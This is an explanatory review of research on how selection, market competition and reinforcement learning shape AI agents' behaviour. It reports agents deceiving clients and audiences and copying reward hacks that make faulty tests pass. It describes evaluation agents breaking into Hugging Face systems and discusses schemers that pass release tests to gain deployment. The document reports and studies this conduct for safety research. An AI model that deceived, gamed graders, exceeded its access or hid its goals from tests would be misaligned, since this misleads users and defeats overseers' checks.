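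Here *z* is the trait, *w* is fitness and *w̄* is average fitness. The covariance is positive when systems with more of the trait also leave more copies. In the example, it raises the deceptive share from 50% to 62.5% in the first round. The second term includes random mutation and deliberate changes, so a developer's foresight can help here. To cancel the first round's increase, developers would have to remove the deception from a fifth of the deceptive copies. They could do that only if they could tell which copies were deceptive.

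Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgment. This would stop systems from gaining copies by winning over a human judge. It would not be enough if the criterion were a coding test that an agent could pass by cheating. The model leaves out communication between AI systems and any adjustment they make to human behaviour.

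### When every copy faces the same risk

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that must choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant might either send a document that someone has asked for or withhold it because it is confidential. The model builds on Brennan and Lo's earlier work on how selection shapes behaviour.

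All the copies of an agent form a lineage. In each generation, every copy chooses one of the two actions before learning which one the environment will reward. This outcome, called the state, is the same for every copy. Each copy that chose the rewarded action leaves *m* copies in the next generation, and the others leave none. In the main example, the state rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%.

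A copy that always does the task succeeds 80% of the time, and no other choice would give it a better chance. But if all the copies do this, the first conduct state destroys the whole lineage, on average after five generations. A lineage that divides its copies between the two actions always has some survivors.

Let *p* be the probability of a task state, here 0.8, and *f* the share of copies that do the task. The lineage multiplies by *mf* in a task state and by *m*(1 − *f*) in a conduct state. Because growth compounds, the long-run rate is the average of the logarithms:

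*G*(*f*) = ln *m* + *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

At the maximum, *p*/*f* equals (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = *p*. The lineage therefore grows fastest when 80% of its copies do the task and 20% follow the rule. A copy in this lineage succeeds only 68% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Setting *f* equal to *p* is also best for traders in the betting market that Blume and Easley analysed.

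Any other split loses growth. Subtracting *G*(*f*) from *G*(*p*) gives the amount:

*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares how often the environment rewards each action with how often the lineage takes it. For a lineage that takes each action half the time, it is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. That lineage grows about 18% less per generation than the best one. The last column of the table assumes that eight of the ten generations reward the task.

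| Copies doing the task | Success rate of a copy | Growth forgone per generation | Size after ten generations, compared with the 80/20 lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.193 | 15% |
| 80% | 68% | 0 | 100% |
| 90% | 74% | 0.044 | 64% |
| 99% | 79.4% | 0.429 | 1.4% |
| 100% | 80% | Infinite | 0% |

This result gives the elimination argument some support, because selection quickly removes the lineage that only ever does the task. But in a conduct state, 80% of the copies in the lineage that replaces it still break the rule. Selection only favours a lineage that never breaks the rule when the environment never rewards breaking it.

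#### Inside and outside the sandbox

Developers often train or test agents in a sandbox, a closed environment in which an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. Every generation there faces a task state, so a lineage multiplies by *mf* each time and grows fastest when all its copies do the task. After ten generations in a sandbox, the 80/20 lineage, which would grow fastest outside, would be only 11% as large as the task-only lineage.

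If the task-only lineage then moves to an environment with conduct states, it survives only until it reaches the first one. Similarly, the checkerspot butterflies at Schneider's Meadow had come to depend on plantain and died out after grazing stopped.

Brennan and colleagues relate the model to an incident in summer 2026. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents' only measure of success was capturing a "flag" from a target program, and the intended route was unavailable for 30–40% of the targets. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that these facts don't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour.

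Giving an agent a second objective with a fixed weight doesn't solve the problem, because if the agent gives any weight to the task's value, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule, even where people never reward breaking it. An agent that learns from what people reward can avoid this. In the model, it counts how often people have rewarded each action in each situation.

Suppose such an agent starts with no preference and meets a situation 100 times, and people never reward the task. It will then do the task about 1% of the time. If it later meets the same situation in a sandbox, where the task is always the rewarded action, it will do the task about 10% of the time after ten exposures and 50% after a hundred. Training on good conduct therefore takes a long time to reverse completely, but violations can become much more common well before that.

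#### What the result depends on

Brennan and colleagues make several assumptions:

- Situations and states are independent from one generation to the next. Their probabilities stay fixed, and the agents' actions don't affect them.
- Every copy in a lineage faces the same state.
- A copy that chose the rewarded action leaves *m* copies, and any other copy leaves none.
- The lineage is so large that the share of copies taking each action is exact.

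The second assumption is essential. If each copy faced its own state, good and bad luck would average out within the lineage. The lineage would multiply by 0.8*m* if every copy did the task, but by only 0.68*m* with the 80/20 split, so the task-only lineage would win. If the state were common to all copies half the time, the best share of copies doing the task would be 88%.

The result also depends on how harsh the penalty is. Suppose copies that chose the wrong action still left a fraction *r* as many copies as the others. The same calculation then gives a best share of (0.8 − 0.2*r*)/(1 − *r*), which reaches 100% when *r* is one quarter. Selection would then favour the task-only lineage even though it lost three quarters of its usual copies in each conduct state. Competition removes this lineage if one violation ends a product, but may not if the company only loses many customers or retrains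 the model.

The probability *p* describes what evaluators reward, including their mistakes. If they notice rule-breaking in only half of the conduct states and reward the completed task in the others, they reward the task in 90% of generations overall, and 90% of the copies in the fastest-growing lineage do it. If they never notice rule-breaking, they reward the same behaviour that is rewarded in a sandbox, and the task-only lineage is safe.

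More foresight or faster learning would not correct mistakes in the evaluators' criteria. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) extends the model to lineages that inherit learned improvements and to agents that design and select their own variants. Ordinary selection can be extremely slow when the well-adapted lineage starts out rare. If the agents learn well enough, inheriting improvements is faster, and designing and selecting variants is faster still. But if the evaluators' criteria are wrong, both processes also reach the wrong behaviour sooner.

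## Experiments with competing language-model agents

The models by Harris and by Brennan and colleagues predict where selection leads for a given set of payoffs. Researchers have begun to test such predictions by placing language models in small simulated markets. Because the researchers set the selection criterion, they can measure harms that it leaves out. Most of these markets only rank or train agents. But Pilgrim and colleagues built one in which failed agents disappear and successful ones leave altered copies, so it meets all of Lewontin's requirements.

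### A market with bankruptcy and inheritance

In each of 25 rounds, Pilgrim and colleagues gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. Its replacement received a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

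In one market, a wrong answer cost the agent 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token (word fragment) it wrote. The agents didn't know the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could plan to exploit it. The table shows averages over ten runs of each market and of a control without selection.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
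|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The two markets were about equally harsh at the start. With fines, an agent needed 80% accuracy to break even, so one with 37% accuracy lost about 215 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. With token charges, an agent broke even at 100 tokens, and one that wrote 309 also lasted about five rounds.

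Rewording a prompt can change an agent's behaviour even without selection. A language model that rewrites instructions might, for example, tend to add advice about being careful. This effect is the second term of the Price equation, the average change from parent to offspring. To isolate it, the researchers ran a control in which they replaced two randomly chosen agents each round with reworded copies of other randomly chosen agents.

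Accuracy in the control rose to 67%, although with ten runs this could be chance. Rewording may therefore explain part of the rise to 94% in the market with fines. But that market replaced fewer than one agent per round, so rewording had less opportunity to affect accuracy, and the market's final accuracy was still significantly higher than the control's. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence of selection, because accuracy in the control rose.

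Charging for tokens reduced accuracy because this model multiplies large numbers by writing out the steps. Across 1,751 agents, average token use and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was about as strong in the control, so selection did not create it. Mobility and exposure to lamps are similarly correlated in the ermine moth. Selection for short answers favoured prompts such as "You are a silent calculator", and agents with these prompts got the multiplications wrong. In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

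Each answer in this market cost 100 units, so a buyer would have paid about 270 units per correct answer in the first round and 1,000 in the last. Agents wrote fewer tokens per answer over time, but the number of tokens per correct answer rose from about 840 to 1,600. In the market with fines, it ended at about 470.

Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing markets that price both accuracy and tokens. Their averages give an idea of how large the fine would have to be. Suppose that a careful agent writes 443 tokens and errs 6% of the time, while a terse one writes 160 tokens and errs 90% of the time. With a fine of *F* per error, the careful agent does better if

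0.06*F* + 443 < 0.90*F* + 160,

which requires *F* to be more than about 337 units. A smaller fine would still leave the terse agent ahead, even though it would be a real penalty for mistakes.

The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and it had no customers who could take their business elsewhere. Pilgrim and colleagues also adjusted some settings after a pilot. After 25 rounds, the average agent in the market with token charges was still losing about 60 units a round, so the experiment may have ended before that population settled.

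### Winning over an audience

Customers can punish a dishonest seller only if they notice the dishonesty. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to please simulated audiences that could not check what they read. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and another language model played 20 people who chose between them.

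The simpler training method reinforced the messages that most of the audience preferred and discarded the rest. A second method, called text feedback, also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. This is training selection among messages, since no agent went out of business. The selection criterion was the audience's choice, with no penalty for falsehood. Afterwards, a separate model compared the messages with the original product descriptions, biographies and articles.

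The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that training made no difference to the audience.

| Task | Model | Win rate against its untrained version | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
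| Elections | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception mostly rose along with success, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. Both models also used populist rhetoric more often in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in social media posts.

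The effects are smaller than the headline figures suggest. The abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, but this is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. In the sales task, Qwen made about four more misleading pitches in 1,024. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3% gain, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%.

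Llama's social media posts are an exception. They became both more popular and more accurate, so deception was not the only way to win. The results also depend on the audience's tastes. When El and Zou described the simulated people by demographic facts such as age and income instead of short biographies, misleading sales pitches and populism still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

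Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. They only said which description would make them more likely to buy, so they had no chance to buy the product and find a claim false. El and Zou note that users with outside knowledge might penalise fabrication, which would reduce the effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also reports that training for persuasion alone can produce misaligned behaviour and safeguards can reduce it.

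### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Agents can also adapt without training by changing their own instructions. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had agents compete for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile listing its true abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played the client and picked a winner based only on the bidders' statements. An auditor with access to the private profiles counted the deceptive claims but had no influence on the result.

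After bidding, an agent reviewed the session and rewrote its instructions. The table shows what changed when the researchers had neither allowed nor forbidden deception.

| Model | Contracts won before rewriting | Contracts won after | Deceptive share of turns before | Deceptive share of turns after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
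| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

After rewriting, all six models won more contracts and deceived more, although their abilities in the scenarios had not changed. They had already made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions before rewriting anything. More deceptive models did not always win more contracts. Grok-4 was the least deceptive after rewriting but won twice as many as DeepSeek. Some of the increase in contracts may come from better salesmanship rather than deception.

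Ying and colleagues also told some agents to aim for honesty when rewriting their own instructions, and others to aim for deception. Some of the agents told to be honest won often, and Gemini won every contract. But in this group, Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session, concentrated in fewer turns, compared with fewer than four among agents given no such guidance. The group's results therefore don't show how well honest agents compete.

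When the researchers tested strategies from one scenario in nine new ones, the deceptive strategies of Gemini and Qwen won all nine contracts, while Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won about six. Ying and colleagues conclude from such results that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative does better. Their experiment can't establish this because each agent rewrote its instructions only once and no agent replaced another. A proper test would introduce a few honest bidders into a population of deceivers and track how their numbers change.

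The client also never found out whether a winning bidder could do the work. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may not capture how reputations develop over time. In a market with repeat business, a bidder that promised what it couldn't deliver might win one contract but lose later ones.

### A market in which harm loses money

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque et al., 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. Its agents earned points, called karma, by choosing a meme about a news event and an online community to post it in. The options included funny memes and harmful ones, such as ones mocking a disability or calling for violence. In a tournament between ten models, those that chose fewer harmful memes generally finished higher.

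The top three, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose harmful memes 22–23% of the time and ended with 69,000–74,000 karma. The bottom two, both Gemma models, chose them about 90% of the time and ended with 32,000–40,000. The models in between did not rank strictly by how rarely they chose harmful memes. Mistral Large, with harmful memes in half its posts, came fourth, ahead of two models that chose them 29% of the time.

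The leading models may also have been better at picking communities, so the ranking alone doesn't show that harmful memes lowered the other agents' karma. Sakib and colleagues therefore recalculated each agent's total, replacing the result of every harmful choice with that agent's average result for a funny meme. Nine of the ten agents would have earned more, and Gemma3-27B, which finished last, would have gained about 25,000 karma.

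#### How the payoffs produced this result

Harmful memes lost because of how the researchers had set the payoffs. Let *b* be a meme's basic popularity. A meme in the right community earned 6*b*. Moderators removed harmful memes with probability *p*, and a removed meme earned nothing and cost the agent 4*b*. The expected karma from a harmful meme was therefore

(1 − *p*) × 6*b* − *p* × 4*b* = (6 − 10*p*)*b*.

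With *p* = 0.3, as in the tournament, this is 3*b*, half of what a funny meme of equal popularity earned. Harmful memes were more popular on average, but not by enough to make up the difference. The best harmful option had an expected value of 2,854 karma, compared with 5,425 for the best funny one, and was worse in all 98 events. Sakib and colleagues calculate that harmful memes would typically become competitive only if moderators removed fewer than about 9% of them.

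The researchers only ranked the agents and never copied or replaced them, so the tournament shows that posting harmful memes lowered an agent's karma, but not that competition would eliminate the habit. If they had copied agents in proportion to expected karma, a type that always posted the best harmful meme would have fallen from 99% of the population to 1% in about 14 generations. If no memes had been removed, the best harmful meme would have earned about 5,700 karma, roughly 5% more than the best funny one, and the harmful type would have taken over in about 180 generations under the same copying rule.

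#### What the threat of elimination did

The agents kept choosing offensive memes even though they knew that these had a 30% chance of removal and that removal carried a penalty. In separate tests without competitors, a version of the game with a threat of elimination increased harmful choices in all ten models, by 15 percentage points on average. In that version, the models were also told that cautious play had caused past losses, which could have encouraged risky choices. Sakib and colleagues therefore tested the elements of the prompt separately on three models. Asking for as much karma as possible did not increase harmful choices, but adding an elimination rule in calm language raised them from 30% to 39%.

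Posting a harmful meme was a poor gamble even for an agent that only a lucky win could save, because a harmful meme that escaped removal earned little more than a funny one. The prospect of elimination therefore pushed agents towards a choice that made elimination more likely. In the tournament, agents also chose harmful memes more often after a removal (63%) than after a round without one (35%). Agents that often posted harmful memes also had more posts removed, but judging by each model's average rates, this would explain only about five points of the 28-percentage-point gap.

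#### Other markets that reward useful work

*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten users who could switch between AI systems. The users asked factual questions, learned whether each answer was correct and adjusted their preferences. Qwen3, the most accurate of the seven models, received 58% of the questions in the second half of one simulation. It reached only 36% when it entered the market halfway through another simulation, so entering early helped.

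The weaker models kept small shares, partly because users sometimes tried a system at random. After Qwen3's late entry, GPT-OSS, the least accurate model, received 6.4% of the questions, while Llama 3.3, which had scored almost twice as high on the same questions, received 5.6%. Users who could see every mistake moved towards the best model, but they kept using the worst one and did not rank the weaker ones correctly.

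*Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a market in which agents reproduce. Agents work together on a task, and those whose work helps later steps accumulate wealth, survive longer and are more likely to be the source of new variants. In one run, the agents that carried out planned steps left the most descendants because they most often took part in attempts that earned a reward.

### Cheating that spreads by imitation

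A harmful habit can also spread without any agent being replaced. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each a separate session of one of six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. They were instructed not to write code to fit particular tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

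When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid put agents in teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions, with labels showing whether the system had accepted them. In the first round, before there were any submissions to read, 33% cheated. Vaid traced most of this increase to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests.

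Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. That comparison could be misleading if some problems tempted more agents to cheat, so Vaid also planted cheats in the record. Planting one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1.

Rejecting cheats only partly prevented other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats still cheated. Agents could learn even from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that honest code couldn't. A warning from an honest teammate worked better, but mainly before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% for an accepted one.

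#### Why copying is different from selection

Selection changes a population by changing which agents are in it. In Vaid's experiments, no agent multiplied or disappeared because of its behaviour, and the models' weights stayed fixed. Agents began to cheat because of what they had read. A behaviour can spread this way without benefiting anyone, as long as it is visible and easy to adopt.

Cheating spread quickly in Vaid's largest experiment. Each of 12 networks had 256 agents, including one planted cheater, and each agent saw the unlabelled submissions of six neighbours. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2% of the time. In networks without warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. At a rate of 44%, one cheater with six honest neighbours would produce about 2.6 new cheaters in the next round. This is probably an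 overestimate, because the 44% includes agents with several cheating neighbours. For cheating to stop growing under this simple model, the chance of copying would have to fall below one in six.

Imitation is also easier to reverse than selection. When the agents in the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. The habit of cheating lasted longer if an agent continued in the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. Of the new agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

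Competition between agents would do little to stop this kind of cheating. If a manager replaced a cheating agent with a fresh copy of the same model, the new agent would probably cheat too, because it would read the same record. Clearing the record might work better, but Vaid has not yet tested that.

Some models may cheat less than others, which would give selection better agents to favour. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid points out that how models rank may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A customer who kept only the agents whose code passed every visible test would also have dropped Claude, because honest code always failed at least one.

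Copying turns into selection when agents copy whatever succeeds. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), simulated users choose a model and an attitude for their AI assistants, which then play games for payoffs. Each user compares results with a random peer and adopts the peer's choice with a probability that follows an S-shaped curve, such as

1/(1 + exp(−β × (peer's payoff − own payoff))).

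With β = 1, the value used there, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time and a peer who earned one point more 73% of the time. Payoffs now affect what spreads, as they do in natural selection. Occasional random changes keep the population fluctuating around a typical mixture, so rarer types never disappear permanently.

### Which markets charged for the harm

The table compares the five main studies by whether a harmful act reduced the agent's own success.

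| Study | What counted as success | Cost of the harm to the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues, errors fined | Profit | 500 units per wrong answer | Accuracy rose |
| Pilgrim and colleagues, tokens charged | Profit | None | Accuracy collapsed |
| El and Zou | The audience's choice | None | Most harms increased |
| Ying and colleagues | The client's choice | None | Deception and contracts increased |
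| Sakib and colleagues | Karma | A 30% risk of removal and a penalty | Less harmful agents usually finished higher |
| Vaid | Acceptance by visible tests | None if the cheat passed | Cheating spread by imitation |

The results fit the third condition for removal, that the flaw puts the agent at a disadvantage under the selection criterion. But the studies used different models, tasks and measures of harm, so the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison between the two markets run by Pilgrim and colleagues is firmer, because both used the same model and task. Theirs was also the only one of the five studies in which bankruptcy and copying decided which agents remained.

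Bankruptcy and copying matter because a penalty may not change the behaviour of the agents that receive it. When Sakib and colleagues told agents that the risk of removal had risen from 30% to 50%, the agents did not make harmful choices less often. At the higher risk, a harmful choice earned about 500 karma on average and any other choice about 3,100. A market of such agents would become less harmful only if someone replaced the losing agents with copies of the winning ones.

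A market also can't penalize a harm that nobody in it detects. Pilgrim and colleagues could impose fines for errors because a computer can check arithmetic, and Sakib and colleagues had classified every meme before the game began. The clients and audiences in the other markets could judge the agents only by what the agents said.

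## Reinforcement learning as a selection process

Agents in the simulated markets competed with each other, whereas in reinforcement learning the competitors are the different ways one model might respond to a task. The model attempts the task several times, and a grader, usually a computer program, scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This meets Lewontin's requirements for selection, because attempts vary, training strengthens some more than others, and the weights carry the change into later attempts.

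The grader's score is therefore the selection criterion. Training removes a hack that lowers the score and strengthens one that fools the grader.

### When a hack takes over

Suppose a model has two strategies for a set of programming tasks. The honest strategy is to try to solve each task, which succeeds on a share *h* of tasks and earns a reward of 1 for each. The other strategy is to exploit a grader error that affects a share *e* of tasks, which earns 1 on each of those tasks without solving it. All other attempts earn 0.

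Let *p* be the probability that the model uses the exploit. Training controls it through a single number θ, with *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). The average reward is

*J* = *pe* + (1 − *p*)*h*.

A policy-gradient method changes θ in proportion to how steeply *J* rises with it. With a step size of α, each update adds on average

α*p*(1 − *p*)(*e* − *h*)

to θ. The exploit spreads if *e* is greater than *h* and shrinks if it is smaller.

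If honest work solves 60% of the tasks and the error affects 70%, the exploit replaces honest work. The average reward rises from about 0.6 to 0.7, while the share of tasks the model really solves falls from about 60% to zero. Skalse and colleagues define a hackable proxy by this kind of reversal. If the error affected only 50% of the tasks, the same training would remove the exploit, consistent with the elimination argument.

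Harder tasks favour the exploit because honest work succeeds less often on them. If an error affects 40% of tasks, exploiting it is rewarded less often than honest work that solves 80% of all tasks, but more often than honest work that solves only 30%.

A developer could subtract an amount *c* from the model's reward whenever the exploit fails. The exploit then spreads only if *e* is greater than (*h* + *c*)/(1 + *c*). With *h* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.5, the threshold rises from 60% to about 73%.

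The fine won't help if the model can tell which tasks have the grading error. It can then cheat on those and work honestly on the rest, which earns *e* + (1 − *e*)*h*. That is *e*(1 − *h*) more than honest work alone, so the mixed strategy earns more whenever the grader makes any errors and honest work sometimes fails. With errors on 5% of tasks and *h* = 0.6, the advantage is only 0.02, but nothing in the reward offsets it.

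A rare exploit spreads slowly, however, because the factor *p*(1 − *p*) makes each update tiny. In the earlier arithmetic for animals, rarity caused only a modest delay. The table shows roughly how many updates the exploit needs to reach half of all attempts, with *e* = 0.7, *h* = 0.6 and α = 1.

| Exploit's share of attempts at the start | Updates needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 133 |
| 1% | 1,082 |
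| 0.1% | 10,128 |
| 0.01% | 100,174 |

An exploit that starts at zero never spreads in this model, however well it would score. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls the advantage of behaviour that is common at the start "rich-get-richer dynamics". Some training methods rescale their updates, which can help rare strategies catch up.

### Traits that rise along with the reward

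Training can also strengthen traits the developer never meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that the Price equation, which Harris applied to self-designing AI systems, also describes a single model in training. The population is all possible prompt-response pairs, and a pair's fitness is its probability after an update divided by its probability before.

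The equation's second term is zero for a trait visible in the text, such as flattery, because a response is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Only the covariance remains, so the trait becomes more common if it tends to appear in responses that training strengthens. Biologists call this effect selection on correlated traits, and it may explain why ermine moths in brightly lit towns have smaller wings.

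Soubki and colleagues first checked this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The reward depended only on a response's quality. Training made a trait more frequent if it was more common among good responses than bad ones, and less frequent if the reverse was true. If no response showed the trait, its frequency could not change.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and the model earned a reward only for a correct answer. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the training run. Afterwards, the researchers gave each model 512 questions with wrong hints and checked whether swapping one wrong hint for another changed the answer. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every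 wrong hint.

Deferring to the hint was useful in itself in this experiment, not just carried along with other traits. With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, while a copied hint might be right 50% of the time or more. For a model that is poor at arithmetic, copying is a good proxy for the right answer, so training did not discourage it. Copying became a problem when the hints stopped being reliable, as it did for animals whose cues stopped matching their environment. The experiment used a very small model and simple sums, so it doesn't show how strongly larger models would come to rely on hints.

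### Which motives training favours

Two models can behave identically during training for different reasons. One coding agent might pass the tests because it is trying to write working code, and another because it is trying to get a high score. They would act differently if a high score no longer required working code.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, try to predict which motives training will leave in place. They define a motive as a pattern of computation that favours actions expected to lead to some result. They use the term to predict behaviour and don't claim that the AI has feelings or even a coherent long-term goal. A motive gains influence to the extent that the actions it produces cause training to strengthen it.

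Mallen and Shlegeris's main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from another model. If some tests are faulty, an agent that aims to pass only the correct ones, as the developer intended, is at a disadvantage because it could earn more reward by passing the faulty ones too. They identify three kinds of motive that could earn the maximum reward.

| Kind of motive | What the model aims at | Likely behaviour once deployed |
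|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | High reward, or keeping its influence on the deployed model | Continues to do whatever training would reward |
| Scheming | A long-term goal that it can pursue only if it is deployed | Seeks lasting power |
| A mixture of narrow motives | Several smaller aims that together score well | Depends on the mixture |

Reward-seeking is one form of fitness-seeking, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that it has no special advantage over the other forms.

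The model can also be used to predict when training would remove wireheading. Suppose an agent aims to raise the reward recorded in its log files. If it edits the files but the training process doesn't read them, the edits earn it no reward, and training will replace the habit with more productive behaviour. If it can't edit the files, the best way to raise the recorded reward is to pass the tests, so training strengthens the motive to raise it. If its edits do change the reward that training uses, training favours the tampering itself, as in the experiment where Africa and Ting let Llama grade its own summaries.

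Mallen and Shlegeris also imagine a "wireheader" that aims at the internal activity that normally accompanies reward. During training it would behave much like a reward-seeker, so selection on behaviour would barely favour one over the other. The two would behave differently if someone offered them a way to have that activity without doing any work.

Developers apply a further round of selection when they test a finished model and decide whether to release it. They can run what Mallen and Shlegeris call an "honest test", in which they offer the model a real reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal itself, but a schemer that recognised the test would decline because it needs to be deployed. Such a test could remove the reward-seekers and leave the more dangerous schemers, unless the developers had other ways to find them. Schemers may also make mistakes,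 such as taking a test for a real opportunity.

#### Varied training

A mixture of narrow motives may be enough to earn high reward if training always uses the same few kinds of task. In an unfamiliar environment, though, the model has no learned trick for earning reward. If it can work out what the grader will reward, Mallen and Shlegeris expect training to strengthen the general habit of doing so.

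Arguments about which traits spread during training have mostly been qualitative. Van der Weij and colleagues aim to make them quantitative in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several training pipelines and models.

A calculation shows why varied training could favour a general strategy. Suppose a model gets 1,000 updates, divided equally among several environments, each with its own trick. Each update strengthens two things, the trick for that environment and the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. It multiplies the weight of both by exp(0.01), or about 1.01. Each trick starts with 1,000 times the weight of the general strategy.

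| Number of environments | General strategy's final weight relative to each trick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 20 |

With four or more environments, the general strategy overtakes the tricks, although no single task rewards it more than a trick. The calculation assumes that what the model learns in one environment transfers fully to the others, and it leaves out how slowly rare strategies spread at first.

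*Physics of RL* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different toy model. More varied training can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

Varied training environments should also help honest general skills. A reader's comment on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic probably transfers well between environments without being a form of reward-seeking. Narrow tricks should therefore become less common, and what replaces them should depend on how often honest skill and pleasing the grader lead to different actions.

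### The exploration objection

The AI researcher Alex Turner and others think arguments of this kind start from a mistaken assumption about training. Training strengthens the computations that were active when the model did something that scored well, rather than searching through every possible policy for the one with the highest score. A robot that earns rewards for putting away rubbish will therefore develop routines for noticing and grabbing rubbish, and need not represent reward at all.

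If the robot later discovered that it could press its own reward button, it might well decline to, because it would then put away less rubbish. Tomasik expected sophisticated AI systems to avoid wireheading for much the same reason. A further part of the objection is that training cannot strengthen button-pressing if the robot never presses the button. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) explains that exploration determines which policies and motives the reward evaluates.

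A hack may never appear during training, even if the model has no reason to avoid it. Soubki and colleagues trained the model on 12,800 responses in each run, eight for each of 1,600 questions. A hack with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in any response would have a 28% chance of never appearing in a run of that size. For a hack with a one in a million chance, that figure would be about 99%.

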